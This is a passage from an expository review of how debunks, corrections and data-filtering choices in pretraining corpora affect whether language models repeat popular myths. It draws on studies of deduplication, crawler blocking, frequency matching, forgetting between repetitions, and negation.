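A correction is usually a separate document. A corrigendum to a law may consist of a few lines with an instruction to replace "one year" with "two years" in a numbered article. Pretraining doesn't apply that instruction to the original law. The two texts appear at different points in training, probably among unrelated documents, and only the law's number links them.

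Corrections also come later than errors, so the error has longer to spread. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which versions various models predicted best. The RedPajama model's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but the model predicted versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its data were from before 2023, because web crawls had picked up many old copies. If an editor had removed a myth from an article in 2021, old copies containing the myth would have outnumbered the corrected ones.

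The same study suggests that repeating newer text in the training data could help. Models trained on the Pile, an older corpus, closely matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which the Pile's builders had deliberately included three times. When Cheng and colleagues looked at a model trained on a version of the Pile without these repeats, the best match moved to an earlier date.

Developers remove most duplicates, which can help or hurt a correction. For Olmo 3, removing exact copies reduced the number of web pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion, and removing near-identical ones reduced it to 9.8 billion. The developers kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a similar preference in the second version of that corpus, whose builders worked from the newest crawl back to the oldest. When a site corrects its own page and changes little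 else, such a rule tends to keep the corrected version. But the most recently crawled page isn't always the most recently revised. If the crawler visits an outdated copy on another site a week after it visits the corrected original, the rule keeps the outdated copy.

Other developers choose by source. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping whichever near-copy comes from the higher-ranked source or has the better quality score. This would favor a correction if the official site ranks above the sites that copied it. Two versions of a law that differ by a single word are near-copies, and none of these methods involves checking which version is true.

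Removing duplicates may also remove a larger share of debunks than of myths. Suppose 300 local newspapers reprint the same fact-check about knuckle-cracking, and 300 forum users each repeat the myth in their own words. Deduplication would reduce the fact-checks to one or a few copies and keep the forum posts. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

Quality filters could have the opposite effect. The Olmo 3 developers trained a program to score web pages by their resemblance to examples of good text, including conversations with AI assistants and ELI5, a set of forum answers that explain things simply. They discarded the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. A clear explanation of why knuckles crack resembles those examples and might score well, but a corrigendum that says only which word to replace does not resemble them, and an earlier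 filter for very short documents might remove it before scoring.

Many people correct a myth in the comments on the page where they read it, but this filtering can remove most pages with comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put test comments into copies of crawled pages and ran the pages through much of the Olmo 3 pipeline. About 72% of the comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. Of the pages with surviving comments, 28.8% passed the rules against spam and malformed text, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those still left passed the quality filter. Overall, 5.5% of the pages with surviving test comments passed all three stages, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments.

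After both steps, roughly one natural comment in twenty would reach the corpus. An English comment would have a better chance, since much of the loss comes from pages in other languages. The filters keep or discard whole pages, so they remove a careful correction if it appears under a badly written article. They would also remove any myth in the same comment section, so these losses reduce the number of both corrections and myths without necessarily changing the ratio between them.

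Some corrections never reach the training data because their publishers exclude crawlers. A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, which the major AI companies generally respect. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In September 2023, the share among reputable sites had been 23%.

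Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar gap for OpenAI's crawler and looked for its effect on training data. Outlets rated highly for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in FineWeb's 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 one, a large relative fall from an already tiny share. They found no general decline in educational quality, and the share of FineWeb text that scored well on that measure rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Some publishers that block most AI crawlers, including the Washington Post and Le Monde, admit OpenAI's under licensing agreements. Crawler blocking therefore threatens newspaper fact-checks, but is probably less of a threat to explanations of knuckle-cracking on educational sites.

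### Popular myths

Gracia's 95.5% is a poor guide to how many popular myths go uncorrected in a corpus. A misprint in a directive gets one official correction, which hardly anyone has a reason to repeat, but many doctors, teachers, journalists and hobbyists debunk popular myths, often naming the myth and refuting it on the same page. Losing any one of these pages matters little, and the correction can't become separated from the error when both are in the same paragraph.

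The available counts from open corpora support this, but they cover only disputed medical claims, some of which are closer to conspiracy theories than to widespread misconceptions. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates how many documents support each claim and what share of the documents on the subject they make up. The table gives some of its figures for Dolma and RedPajama.

| Claimed link | Dolma: share in support | Dolma: documents in support | RedPajama: share in support | RedPajama: documents in support |
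|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 46,000 | 25% | 19,000 |
| Ivermectin and COVID | 30% | 27,000 | 35% | 7,700 |
| 5G and COVID | 13% | 7,000 | 4% | 1,100 |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 56% | 3,300 |
| Antiperspirant and breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 47% | 470 |
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% | 330 | 54% | 83 |
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 330 | 10% | 390 |

The Dolma figures imply that about 100,000 documents discuss vaccines and autism without supporting the claim that they are linked. Some of these may mention the subject without taking a side, but many are probably debunks. For each of the three most discussed claims in Dolma, less than a third of the documents were supportive. Support for less discussed claims varied much more, from low for microchips in vaccines, which people seem to write about mainly to mock or refute, to two thirds of the documents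 for magnet therapy for arthritis. People seem more likely to debunk well-known claims, and a dull but plausible remedy can go largely unchallenged.

Search results from the raw web suggest a similar mixture. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker) describes a competition in which search systems looked for good medical advice in a billion English pages from the unfiltered version of the C4 training corpus. Human assessors judged pages on questions such as whether to put ice on a burn. A plain keyword search that didn't try to favor correct pages scored 0.122 for agreement with an ideal list of helpful pages and 0.144 for agreement with a list of the most harmful ones. Because these scores depend on how high the pages ranked, they show that someone searching the text for advice would have found both helpful and harmful pages early in the results.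 They don't measure the proportion of each on the web.

Clarke and colleagues used the unfiltered pages because the cleaned version of C4, which is meant for training language models, often lacked section headings and other important material. Removing the heading from a debunking page can be worse than removing the whole page. For example, a medical page may list "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" under the heading "Common myths about joints." If the cleaning removes only the heading, the page now states the myth as fact. A count of pages about knuckle-cracking would still include it, and a hasty reader might count it as a correction.

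A page's popularity with readers also does not give it more weight in training. An encyclopedia article that ten million people have read enters the corpus as one document unless other sites copy it or the developer repeats it. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The copy used dates from March 2023, although the mix's web pages run to the end of 2024.

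If developers add corrections by hand, the less famous myths may be the easiest to correct. Dolma has an estimated 330 documents in favor of magnet therapy for arthritis and 170 that are not. A developer could reverse that ratio with a few hundred new pages. Doing the same for a myth with tens of thousands of supporting documents would take far more text, if the model's answers simply match the majority of documents.

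## How often the myth and the truth are repeated

Frequency matching turns a count of documents into a prediction about a model's answers. Suppose that *a* documents assert the myth and *b* documents assert the truth in like contexts, meaning that nothing before the answer hints at which of the two is coming. The truth should then get a probability of

b / (a + b)

If 900 documents name Sydney as the capital of Australia and 100 name Canberra, the rule gives Canberra 100/1,000, or 10%. A model with that split has an average loss of 0.33 on the name of the city. The loss is 0.69 for a model that gives each city 50%, and 2.08 for one that gives Canberra 90%. Further training on these documents would push the last model back towards the myth.

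To raise the probability of Canberra to one half, a developer has to add 800 plain true statements, so that there are 900 on each side. Reaching 90% takes 8,000 additions instead of 800, because the true statements then have to outnumber the 900 false ones by nine to one. Deleting 889 of the false documents would achieve the same, but the developer would have to find them first.

Whether the correct answer's probability is above one half matters most when a program always outputs the model's most probable answer. If Canberra had a probability of 49%, users would get Sydney every time, and at 51% they would get Canberra every time. If the program instead draws answers at random according to their probabilities, about half of the users get Sydney in both cases.

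Fewer true documents need to be added if the false documents give different answers. If the 900 were split evenly between Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane, adding 201 true documents would make Canberra the most probable single answer, with 301 documents against 300 for each rival, although its probability would be only 25%.

The rule gives rough targets for real myths. In Dolma, about 5,000 documents support a link between fluoride and cancer, and about 3,200 do not. Closing the gap would take about 1,800 more true statements, or more if some of the 3,200 documents take no side.

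Counting assertions in a real corpus is harder than this arithmetic suggests. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) estimates how often Wikipedia states a fact by counting the sentences that mention both entities in the fact. By that method, "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" counts as a statement that Sydney is the capital. It is also unclear how much a debunk, which contains both the myth and the truth, adds to the count for each.

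Even if we could count every repetition exactly, a trained model would only approximate the shares in its data. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, showed mathematically that a context with many equally likely continuations takes up more of a model's capacity, and takes longer to learn, than a context with one. In their analysis of a model's final layer, the number of contexts that the layer can store falls roughly in proportion to the number of continuations. This should matter little for a dispute between two answers, because their measure of ambiguity counts an even split as two continuations and a 900-to-100 split as about 1.4.

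### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

When the myth and the truth appear equally often, frequency matching predicts that a model will favor the truth exactly 50% of the time, so any inherent preference for true answers should raise that figure. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* with 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing in the corpus once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The models trained from scratch on this corpus alone, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

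In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. For example, a wrong solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the errors were coherent, with one false rule applied to every problem of a given type. The rule might be to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) always became 6x + 5.

Krestnikov measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

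summed share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many wrong solutions are possible. The table also gives the more common pairwise score, the percentage of problems on which the model favors the correct solution over one particular wrong one.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: summed share | Random errors: pairwise score | Coherent errors: summed share |
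|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random. When one false rule produced the errors, no model gave the correct solution more than half of the probability. The false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability, so scores slightly below 50% are not evidence that the models favored false solutions. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

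The pairwise scores make the preference for truth look much stronger than it is. A model can learn that half of the solutions are wrong without remembering which wrong solution went with which problem. These problems had 12 possible errors on average, so such a model might assign a probability of 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each error. It would then rate the correct solution as much more likely than any single error, even though it had only matched the frequencies of correct and wrong solutions.

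Another of Krestnikov's experiments shows how large this distortion can be. When the smallest model trained on errors from two false rules instead of one, its pairwise score rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while the summed share stayed at about 48%. In an earlier version of the study, Krestnikov used that increase as the main evidence that models filter out inconsistent errors, but withdrew the claim after computing the summed share.

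The summed share has the opposite weakness in small models, because they give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. In a related experiment, a 3.5-million-parameter model that had seen no errors gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. The smaller models' low scores under random errors therefore don't show that they favored the errors.

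The contrast between random and coherent errors also appeared on a second corpus, in which the right and wrong solutions belonged to different problems. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.4% under random errors and 50.1% under a coherent rule. With models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it received between 54.5% and 56.8% under random errors and about 50% under a coherent rule. These models are small by current standards, and nearly all of the evidence comes from formal mathematics.

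However, a consistent error does not always compete on equal terms with the truth. One false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. This error was as consistent as the others, but the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6%, and the smallest model gave it 62.6%. The correct later steps may have favored the right answer to the first step, but Krestnikov did not establish the cause.

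### Whether a misconception resembles a coherent error

A popular misconception resembles a coherent error because people who hold it give the same wrong answer. People who get Australia's capital wrong tend to name Sydney, whereas wrong guesses at a village librarian's birth year would be scattered over decades. The advantage truth had over random errors in Krestnikov's experiments is therefore a poor guide to popular myths.

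However, a false rule covers thousands of problems, so a model can use it to work out the wrong answer to a problem it has never seen, while the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital is a single error that the model has to memorize separately. This belief also conflicts with other text, such as news reports that place Australia's parliament in Canberra. Such text might support the truth, but a count of direct assertions would miss it.

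Krestnikov found some evidence for this when the problems included checks that tied the false rule to other kinds of mathematics. The smallest model favored the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. The rate was lower in larger models, at 60.5% for the one with 86 million parameters. These are pairwise scores, and Krestnikov did not measure the summed share here, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

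In the closest test with ordinary facts, Krestnikov used Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names throughout half of the training text, always changing "France" to "Japan" and "Paris" to "Tokyo", for example. When the models compared the original and altered versions of new paragraphs, they favored the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. The false paragraphs were longer on average, and the test did not correct for this. The replacements were also so thorough that the altered paragraphs agreed with each other, whereas documents that repeat an isolated myth usually don't agree with the rest of a corpus.

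Less of what people write probably conflicts with the arthritis myth than with the Sydney myth, since little else depends on whether cracking knuckles harms the joints. For a myth like that, it is safest to assume that the truth has no advantage when the two appear equally often.

### When one answer outnumbers the other

Krestnikov also trained the smallest model on unequal numbers of true and false solutions. When a single false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model favored the false solution in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% when the rule supplied 70% of the solutions, and to 90% when it supplied 80%. These pairwise scores are not inflated, because each problem had only one possible false solution, but they are percentages of problems, not probabilities. A model that perfectly matched the training frequencies would favor the false solution in every pair once false solutions were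 in the majority, whereas this model did so in most pairs.

Correct solutions that were outnumbered in the training data did better when the errors were random. When four different random errors accompanied each correct solution, a model that matched the training frequencies would have given the correct one a summed share of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% among solutions of equal length. A truth that many people get wrong in different ways can therefore do better than its frequency would predict, but this does not help much against a myth that believers all repeat in the same form.

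Most developers would add corrections to a model that already has some knowledge, so it also matters how new text changes the model's old answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied the reverse case, using continued pretraining to replace true answers with false ones. They paired 52 facts with plausible false alternatives, such as that the rubber object used in hockey is a ball instead of a puck. They wrote both versions in the style of encyclopedias, news, forums, academic prose and social media, then trained four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two.

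| False items in the added data | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The rest of the answers were either correct or ambiguous, and ambiguous answers typically made up 25% to 35% of the total at every dose. Of the unambiguous answers, very roughly one in ten were false at the lowest dose and two in five at the middle dose. These shares are close to what frequency matching on the added data alone would produce. But some answers were correct even when all of the added data was false, so the earlier training still had an effect.

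A model's preference for an answer often stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped quickly. When all of the added data was false, a visible shift began after about 1,000 training steps. At four texts per step, that is about 4,000 texts, or 77 per fact if they were evenly distributed. A developer who tested a correction after 40 texts per fact might wrongly conclude that it did not work.

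Churina and colleagues found that some facts changed much more easily than others under identical training. Surprisingly, the shifts were larger for concrete facts that appear often in ordinary text than for specialized ones. This is mildly encouraging for corrections because it suggests that frequent repetition in pretraining doesn't by itself make an answer hard to change.

However, the added data contained only versions of the 52 facts, so each false answer appeared constantly, without text on other subjects. The experiment shows that a model's answers depend on the proportion of true and false text when that text is all it trains on, but it doesn't show how many corrections an ordinary corpus would need.

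Some documents also influence a model more than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, finetuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts gave one set of details and five texts in another style gave a conflicting set. If the model simply matched frequencies, it would have favored neither style. Instead, it favored details from newspaper-style texts over those from social-media-style texts in 60.7% of test statements, and details from well-spelled texts over those from badly spelled ones in 59.5%. The preference for newspaper style was strong for birth dates (77.6%) and almost absent for employers (52.5%).

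A well-written correction might therefore count for somewhat more than a careless forum post. Li and colleagues found the preference for newspaper style over novels even when they worded the test statements like a novel, so matching the style of the question doesn't fully explain it. But a preference of about 60% when the two versions appear equally often is unlikely to overcome a myth that appears nine times as often as the truth.

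The condition that the contexts be alike also raises a difficulty, because an answer that dominates one context in practice affects the answer in another, whereas frequency matching treats each context separately. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of patterns that shared most of their words but had different correct endings. "Happy New" followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" followed by "Day" would be such a pair. When one pattern was much more common, models increasingly gave its ending in the other context too, despite the word that distinguished the two.

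The rate of these errors rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the patterns, over ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 raised it as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Larger models made more of these errors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the larger models' stronger tendency to compress what they learn.

Both patterns in each pair were correct in their own contexts, so this did not test truth against falsehood. But it suggests that if corrections appear only in distinctive places, such as medical pages about myths about joints, a much more common answer from forums could override them even on a medical question. Corrections written like ordinary questions and conversations would depend less on the model's ability to keep the contexts separate.

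### Forgetting between repetitions

Documents on the same subject usually appear far apart in pretraining, and a model can lose much of what it gained from one before it reaches the next. Chang, Park and colleagues measured this loss in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They resumed pretraining the open model OLMo from several intermediate points, inserted 120 invented passages, including one about a government of Mars, and tracked the probability that the model gave to phrases from them. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between repetitions.

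The probability rose soon after each appearance and then fell as training continued on other text. It did not fall all the way back before the next appearance, so the gains accumulated. Forgetting slowed over time, and the model lost about the same fraction of its gain with each doubling of the time since the last appearance.

The model forgets what it learns from both the myth and its corrections, but corrections are rarer, so the model has more time to forget each one before the next. In a pretraining run of 500,000 steps, 100 corrections would come about 5,000 steps apart, and 900 repetitions of the myth about 556 steps apart. Chang and colleagues infer from the rate of forgetting that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval beyond which the model loses everything it gained from one repetition before the next. A fact repeated at longer intervals would never become probable enough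 to be the model's answer, however long the training lasted.

If the corrections fell below this threshold and the myth did not, the truth would influence the model less than its share of the documents would suggest. But the threshold is an extrapolation, since Chang and colleagues followed the model for about 2,000 steps. Nothing in their corpus contradicted the invented passages, whereas each repetition of a real myth would train the model against the correction. The correction could then need to appear more often for the model to retain it.

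Rewording a correction appears to be better than copying it. Identical repetitions raised probability more at first, even on questions that paraphrased the passage, but the model tended to forget them faster, and identical and reworded passages had led to similar gains by the end of the experiment. Deduplication would also remove most exact copies before training. Larger batches (more documents per training step) slowed forgetting too, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance than the 1-billion-parameter one did.

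### Thresholds in the training mixture

A model can fail to learn a fact repeated thousands of times if the fact makes up too little of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with ordinary web text. They tested whether a model could complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". For a 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies, accuracy stayed near zero until the biographies made up more than about 30% of the training text. For a 410-million-parameter model trained with four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from near zero when they made up 30% of the text to about 80% when they made up 40%.

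Longer training did not fix this. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues extended the small model's training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero.

They explain the jump by the model's limited capacity. Training reduces the total loss, so it favors whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity. If learning general patterns in web text does this better than memorizing a birthplace, the model learns the patterns and not the birthplace. Once the birthplace appears often enough, memorizing it reduces the loss more, and the model quickly learns most of the biographies.

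Larger models have more spare capacity, so they need fewer repetitions to learn a fact. The theory predicts that the minimum frequency falls as a power of the model's size, and experiments with invented biographies gave an exponent of about 1.15. A model ten times larger could then learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. A corrective page that has no effect in a small trial model might therefore work in a full-sized one.

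This helps reconcile the 3,000 repetitions that failed with the 77 or so that were enough in Churina and colleagues' experiment. The small model in the biography experiment had to learn about 320,000 invented people while most of its training text was about something else. The Qwen2.5 models were larger, had already finished pretraining, and were then trained on only 52 facts. The number of repetitions means little unless we know what else the model has to learn at the same time.

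Reducing the number of facts can help a model learn more of them. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of 1.28 million biographies and kept the total amount of biographical text the same, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they discarded only three eighths, accuracy stayed near zero. In continued pretraining on real Wikipedia biographies, adding short entries that listed just a name, a birth date and an occupation increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

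A developer with room for 10,000 corrective pages might then do better to write 100 about each of 100 myths than one about each of 10,000. Short statements might also work better than long articles that mention the correct answer once. The evidence is indirect, since the biographies had no popular false versions to displace. A few hundred corrections would take up very little of a model's capacity. But in this theory, learning depends on how often each fact appears, so keeping the list short would not help a correction that rarely appears in the training data.

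### What is true and what sounds true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that a model's answers can change even when its data mixture stays the same, contrary to what all of the studies above assume. They tested checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from OLMo 3's pretraining to see whether it judged claims by their truth or by how plausible they sounded.

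Each test began with example claims marked true or false, and the right answer was always obvious. "The Renaissance began in Japan," for instance, was marked false. The model then judged a claim whose truth and plausibility conflicted. The test used 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The model could follow the examples by marking either what is true or what sounds true, since both fit.

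OLMo 3 repeatedly switched between the myth and the truth during pretraining, even after trillions of tokens. It also switched back and forth on other tests in which a superficial pattern conflicted with the right answer. In one, the answers to a series of sums went up by one each time until the last sum broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

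Frequency matching can't easily explain these swings. The training documents were in random order, so the proportion that called frogs reptiles would have changed very little between neighboring checkpoints. The model could have continued to favor the right answer to a direct question about frogs while switching between rules for marking claims true or false, so the swings don't show that it kept losing and relearning the facts.

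Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the swings. A single further training step hardly changed the model's answers, even with a large learning rate, so the swings were not momentary noise. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings in the arithmetic tests but did not remove them. Building on work by Gu and colleagues, they propose that general and superficial ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. Larger models relied on superficial patterns less often, but they still switched between the two on harder tasks.

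If that explanation is right, developers could choose training data that keeps a model judging claims by their truth. Wen and colleagues tried something similar for the test with rising sums. They selected pretraining data that had improved the model's performance on the test, continued training a checkpoint on that data, and found that the good performance became stable. They did not try this with the true and false claims, and the data they selected was not corrective text.

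The swings also complicate experiments on corrections. If a researcher trains one model with corrective text and one without, and tests each at a single checkpoint, any difference between them could come from a temporary swing rather than the corrections. Testing several checkpoints from each run would show whether the corrections had a lasting effect.

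## Whether repeating a myth to deny it teaches the myth

If 900 documents name Sydney as Australia's capital and 100 name Canberra, adding 800 that name Canberra evens the count only if they don't also name Sydney. Many real corrections name the myth they deny. People don't show familiarity backfire, meaning that a correction doesn't strengthen their belief in a myth by repeating it. This is weak evidence that repeating myths in pretraining data is harmless, because models keep no separate memory that a claim was false.

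### Where the denial comes

A debunk can deny a myth after stating it, as in "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. This is false," or before, as in "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." The two versions mean the same thing to a reader, but they train a model differently because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

The loss on the first debunk has two parts:

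loss = −ln p(claim) − ln p("This is false" | claim)

The loss on the claim is the same as it would be in a forum post that contains only the claim, because the words "This is false" come later and cannot affect it. This part of the update therefore pushes the model towards the myth just as the forum post would. The loss on the denial trains the model to follow the claim with a denial. That is useful when a user has just stated the myth, but it does nothing directly to stop the model from completing "cracking your knuckles causes" with "arthritis".

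In the second debunk, the model has already seen "It is a myth that" when it predicts "arthritis". How far training on this debunk also raises the probability of "arthritis" in the bare sentence, without the opening, depends on how similarly the model processes the two. For one small training step on the debunk, the effect on the bare sentence is approximately

change in ln p("arthritis" | bare sentence) ≈ step size × (B · D)

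Here B lists how strongly each of the model's parameters affects the log-probability of "arthritis" in the bare sentence, and D lists the same for the debunk. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the same parameters affect the log-probability in the same way in both sentences, the total is large and positive, and the debunk teaches the myth. The total is near zero, and the debunk does little harm, if the log-probability depends on different parameters in each sentence. When the denial comes after the claim and nothing earlier hints at it, the two lists are identical, so the total is a sum of squares and cannot be negative.

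Real pages often give some warning before they state the myth. A fact-checking site may put its verdict below the claim, but the headline or the label "Claim:" comes before both. A heading such as "Common myths about joints" works like "It is a myth that", if the software that cleans web pages keeps it. When a comment refutes the post above it, the myth appears without such a warning. Word order matters too. In "The capital of Australia is not Sydney", "not" comes before the model predicts "Sydney", but in "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" it comes after.

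### Counting debunks for both sides

In the worst case, the model ignores denials completely, so a debunk that names Sydney and Canberra once each counts as one document for each city. Starting from 900 documents for Sydney and 100 for Canberra, 300 such debunks bring the totals to 1,200 and 400. Canberra's share rises from 10% to 400/1,600, or 25%. Adding 300 plain true statements instead would raise it to 400/1,300, or about 31%. With *n* debunks, the share is

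(100 + n) / (1,000 + 2n)

This approaches one half as *n* grows but never reaches it. It is 47.6% after 8,000 debunks, but would be 90% after 8,000 plain true statements.

| What each of the 300 added documents names | Canberra's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sydney once | 7.7% |
| Sydney twice, Canberra once | 21% |
| Sydney once, Canberra once | 25% |
| Canberra once | 31% |
| Sydney once, Canberra twice | 37% |

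Even a model that ignored denials would benefit from most of these debunks, because the truth started with far fewer mentions than the myth. Debunks that name only the myth, as corrections of the knuckle myth often do, would make things worse. If debunks name the truth more often than the myth, enough of them can raise the truth's share of mentions above one half. With two mentions of Canberra for each mention of Sydney, 800 debunks would bring both cities to 1,700 mentions.

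The same debunks would do harm, however, if most documents already stated the truth. If 900 documents named Canberra and 100 named Sydney, adding 300 debunks that name each city once would lower Canberra's share from 90% to 75%. A developer who debunked thousands of obscure errors that the model didn't make could therefore weaken answers that were already right.

A model probably neither ignores denials completely nor handles them perfectly. Let *k* be the fraction of a debunk's mention of Sydney that carries over to ordinary contexts. The number of debunks needed to bring Canberra to one half is then

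800 / (1 − k)

If nothing carries over, 800 debunks are enough, the same as for plain true statements. If half carries over, it takes 1,600, and if nine tenths does, 8,000. Whether debunks are a sensible kind of corrective text depends largely on *k*.

### Why a model might keep the myth inside the debunk

Frequency matching gives a reason to expect a small *k*. A model that matches frequencies separately in each context gives "arthritis" a high probability after "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes" without making it any more likely after "Cracking your knuckles causes" alone. If the myth spilled over into ordinary contexts, it would raise the model's loss on every plain document that states the truth. Training therefore favors keeping the two contexts separate, as long as the model has enough capacity and training examples.

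Trained models seem to have some internal way of marking discredited claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into recurring patterns. One pattern appeared in text about widely discussed but unsupported theories, including replies that rejected them, such as an answer saying there is no evidence that 9/11 was an inside job. Their classifier, trained to separate true statements from false ones, treated this pattern as a sign of falsehood. A model with such a pattern could store a debunked claim as something people say that is false. But Llama 3.1 8B had been post-trained as a chat assistant, which may have produced or strengthened the pattern, and the examples are mostly conspiracy theories rather than everyday misconceptions.

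There is also looser evidence from how finished models answer questions. Web text contains many popular psychology myths, such as that people are either left-brained or right-brained, along with refutations of them. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) finds that people believe such myths more than language models do. This would be surprising if refutations mostly taught the myths they deny. But post-training alone could explain the result, and people who believe a myth may have read fewer refutations than a model has.

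### Learning which words go together

The case for a large *k* is that predicting words from nearby words is easier than learning facts. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, distinguish two things a model can learn from "The capital city of France is Paris". One is co-occurrence, the tendency of "Paris" to appear near "France" and "capital". The other is factual association, the knowledge that Paris is the capital, which the model can use in reasoning.

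To separate them, they invented 20 pairs of linked facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They finetuned models on these facts and measured two ratios. For a real fact, the ratios would look like this:

comparison ratio = p("Paris" | "The capital city of France is") / p("London" | "The capital city of France is")

negation ratio = p("Paris" | "The capital city of France is") / p("Paris" | "The capital city of France is not")

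A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. If it has learned only which words go together, its comparison ratio will be high but its negation ratio will be close to 1, since "France", "capital" and "Paris" appear together with or without "not".

The models trained on plain statements of the facts, with each fact worded ten ways, showed this second pattern. They gave "Copperton" a much higher probability than other cities, but its probability was almost the same after "is not" as after "is".

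The training text contained no denials, so this experiment did not test debunks, but it shows that a newly learned association can carry over almost completely from an affirmative sentence to a negated one. There is reason to expect the reverse too, because B · D has the same value whichever of the two sentences the model trains on. If a small step on "is Copperton" raises the probability of "Copperton" after "is not", a small step on "is not Copperton" should raise it after "is". But that holds only for small steps from the same starting point. Training on both kinds of sentence would also push the model to distinguish them, which training on the plain statements did not.

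Zhang, Li and Wu also wrote text that refers to each fact only indirectly. For a real misconception, such text might read "Sydney is red, Canberra is green and Perth is blue. The capital of Australia is green." All three cities appear with "Australia" equally often, so a model can't use co-occurrence to tell which one is the capital. To predict the last word, it has to connect Canberra with the capital through the color.

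Models trained on either kind of text answered simple questions about the facts almost perfectly. Those trained on the indirect text did much better on multiple-choice questions and on questions that combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for.

| Model | Multiple choice, plain text | Multiple choice, indirect text | Two facts combined, plain text | Two facts combined, indirect text |
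|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 58.2% | 98.8% | 38.8% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 42.5% | 100% | 35.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 53.1% | 98.8% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

After training on the indirect text, the two ratios were also what we would expect from a model that knows the facts. The likely reason is that word pairings are enough to minimize the loss on plain text, and then nothing pushes the model to learn more. Undoing the effects of training one layer at a time supported this explanation by showing that the two kinds of learning affect different parts of the network. After training on plain text, simple recall depended mostly on changes in the middle layers, while performance on multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third.

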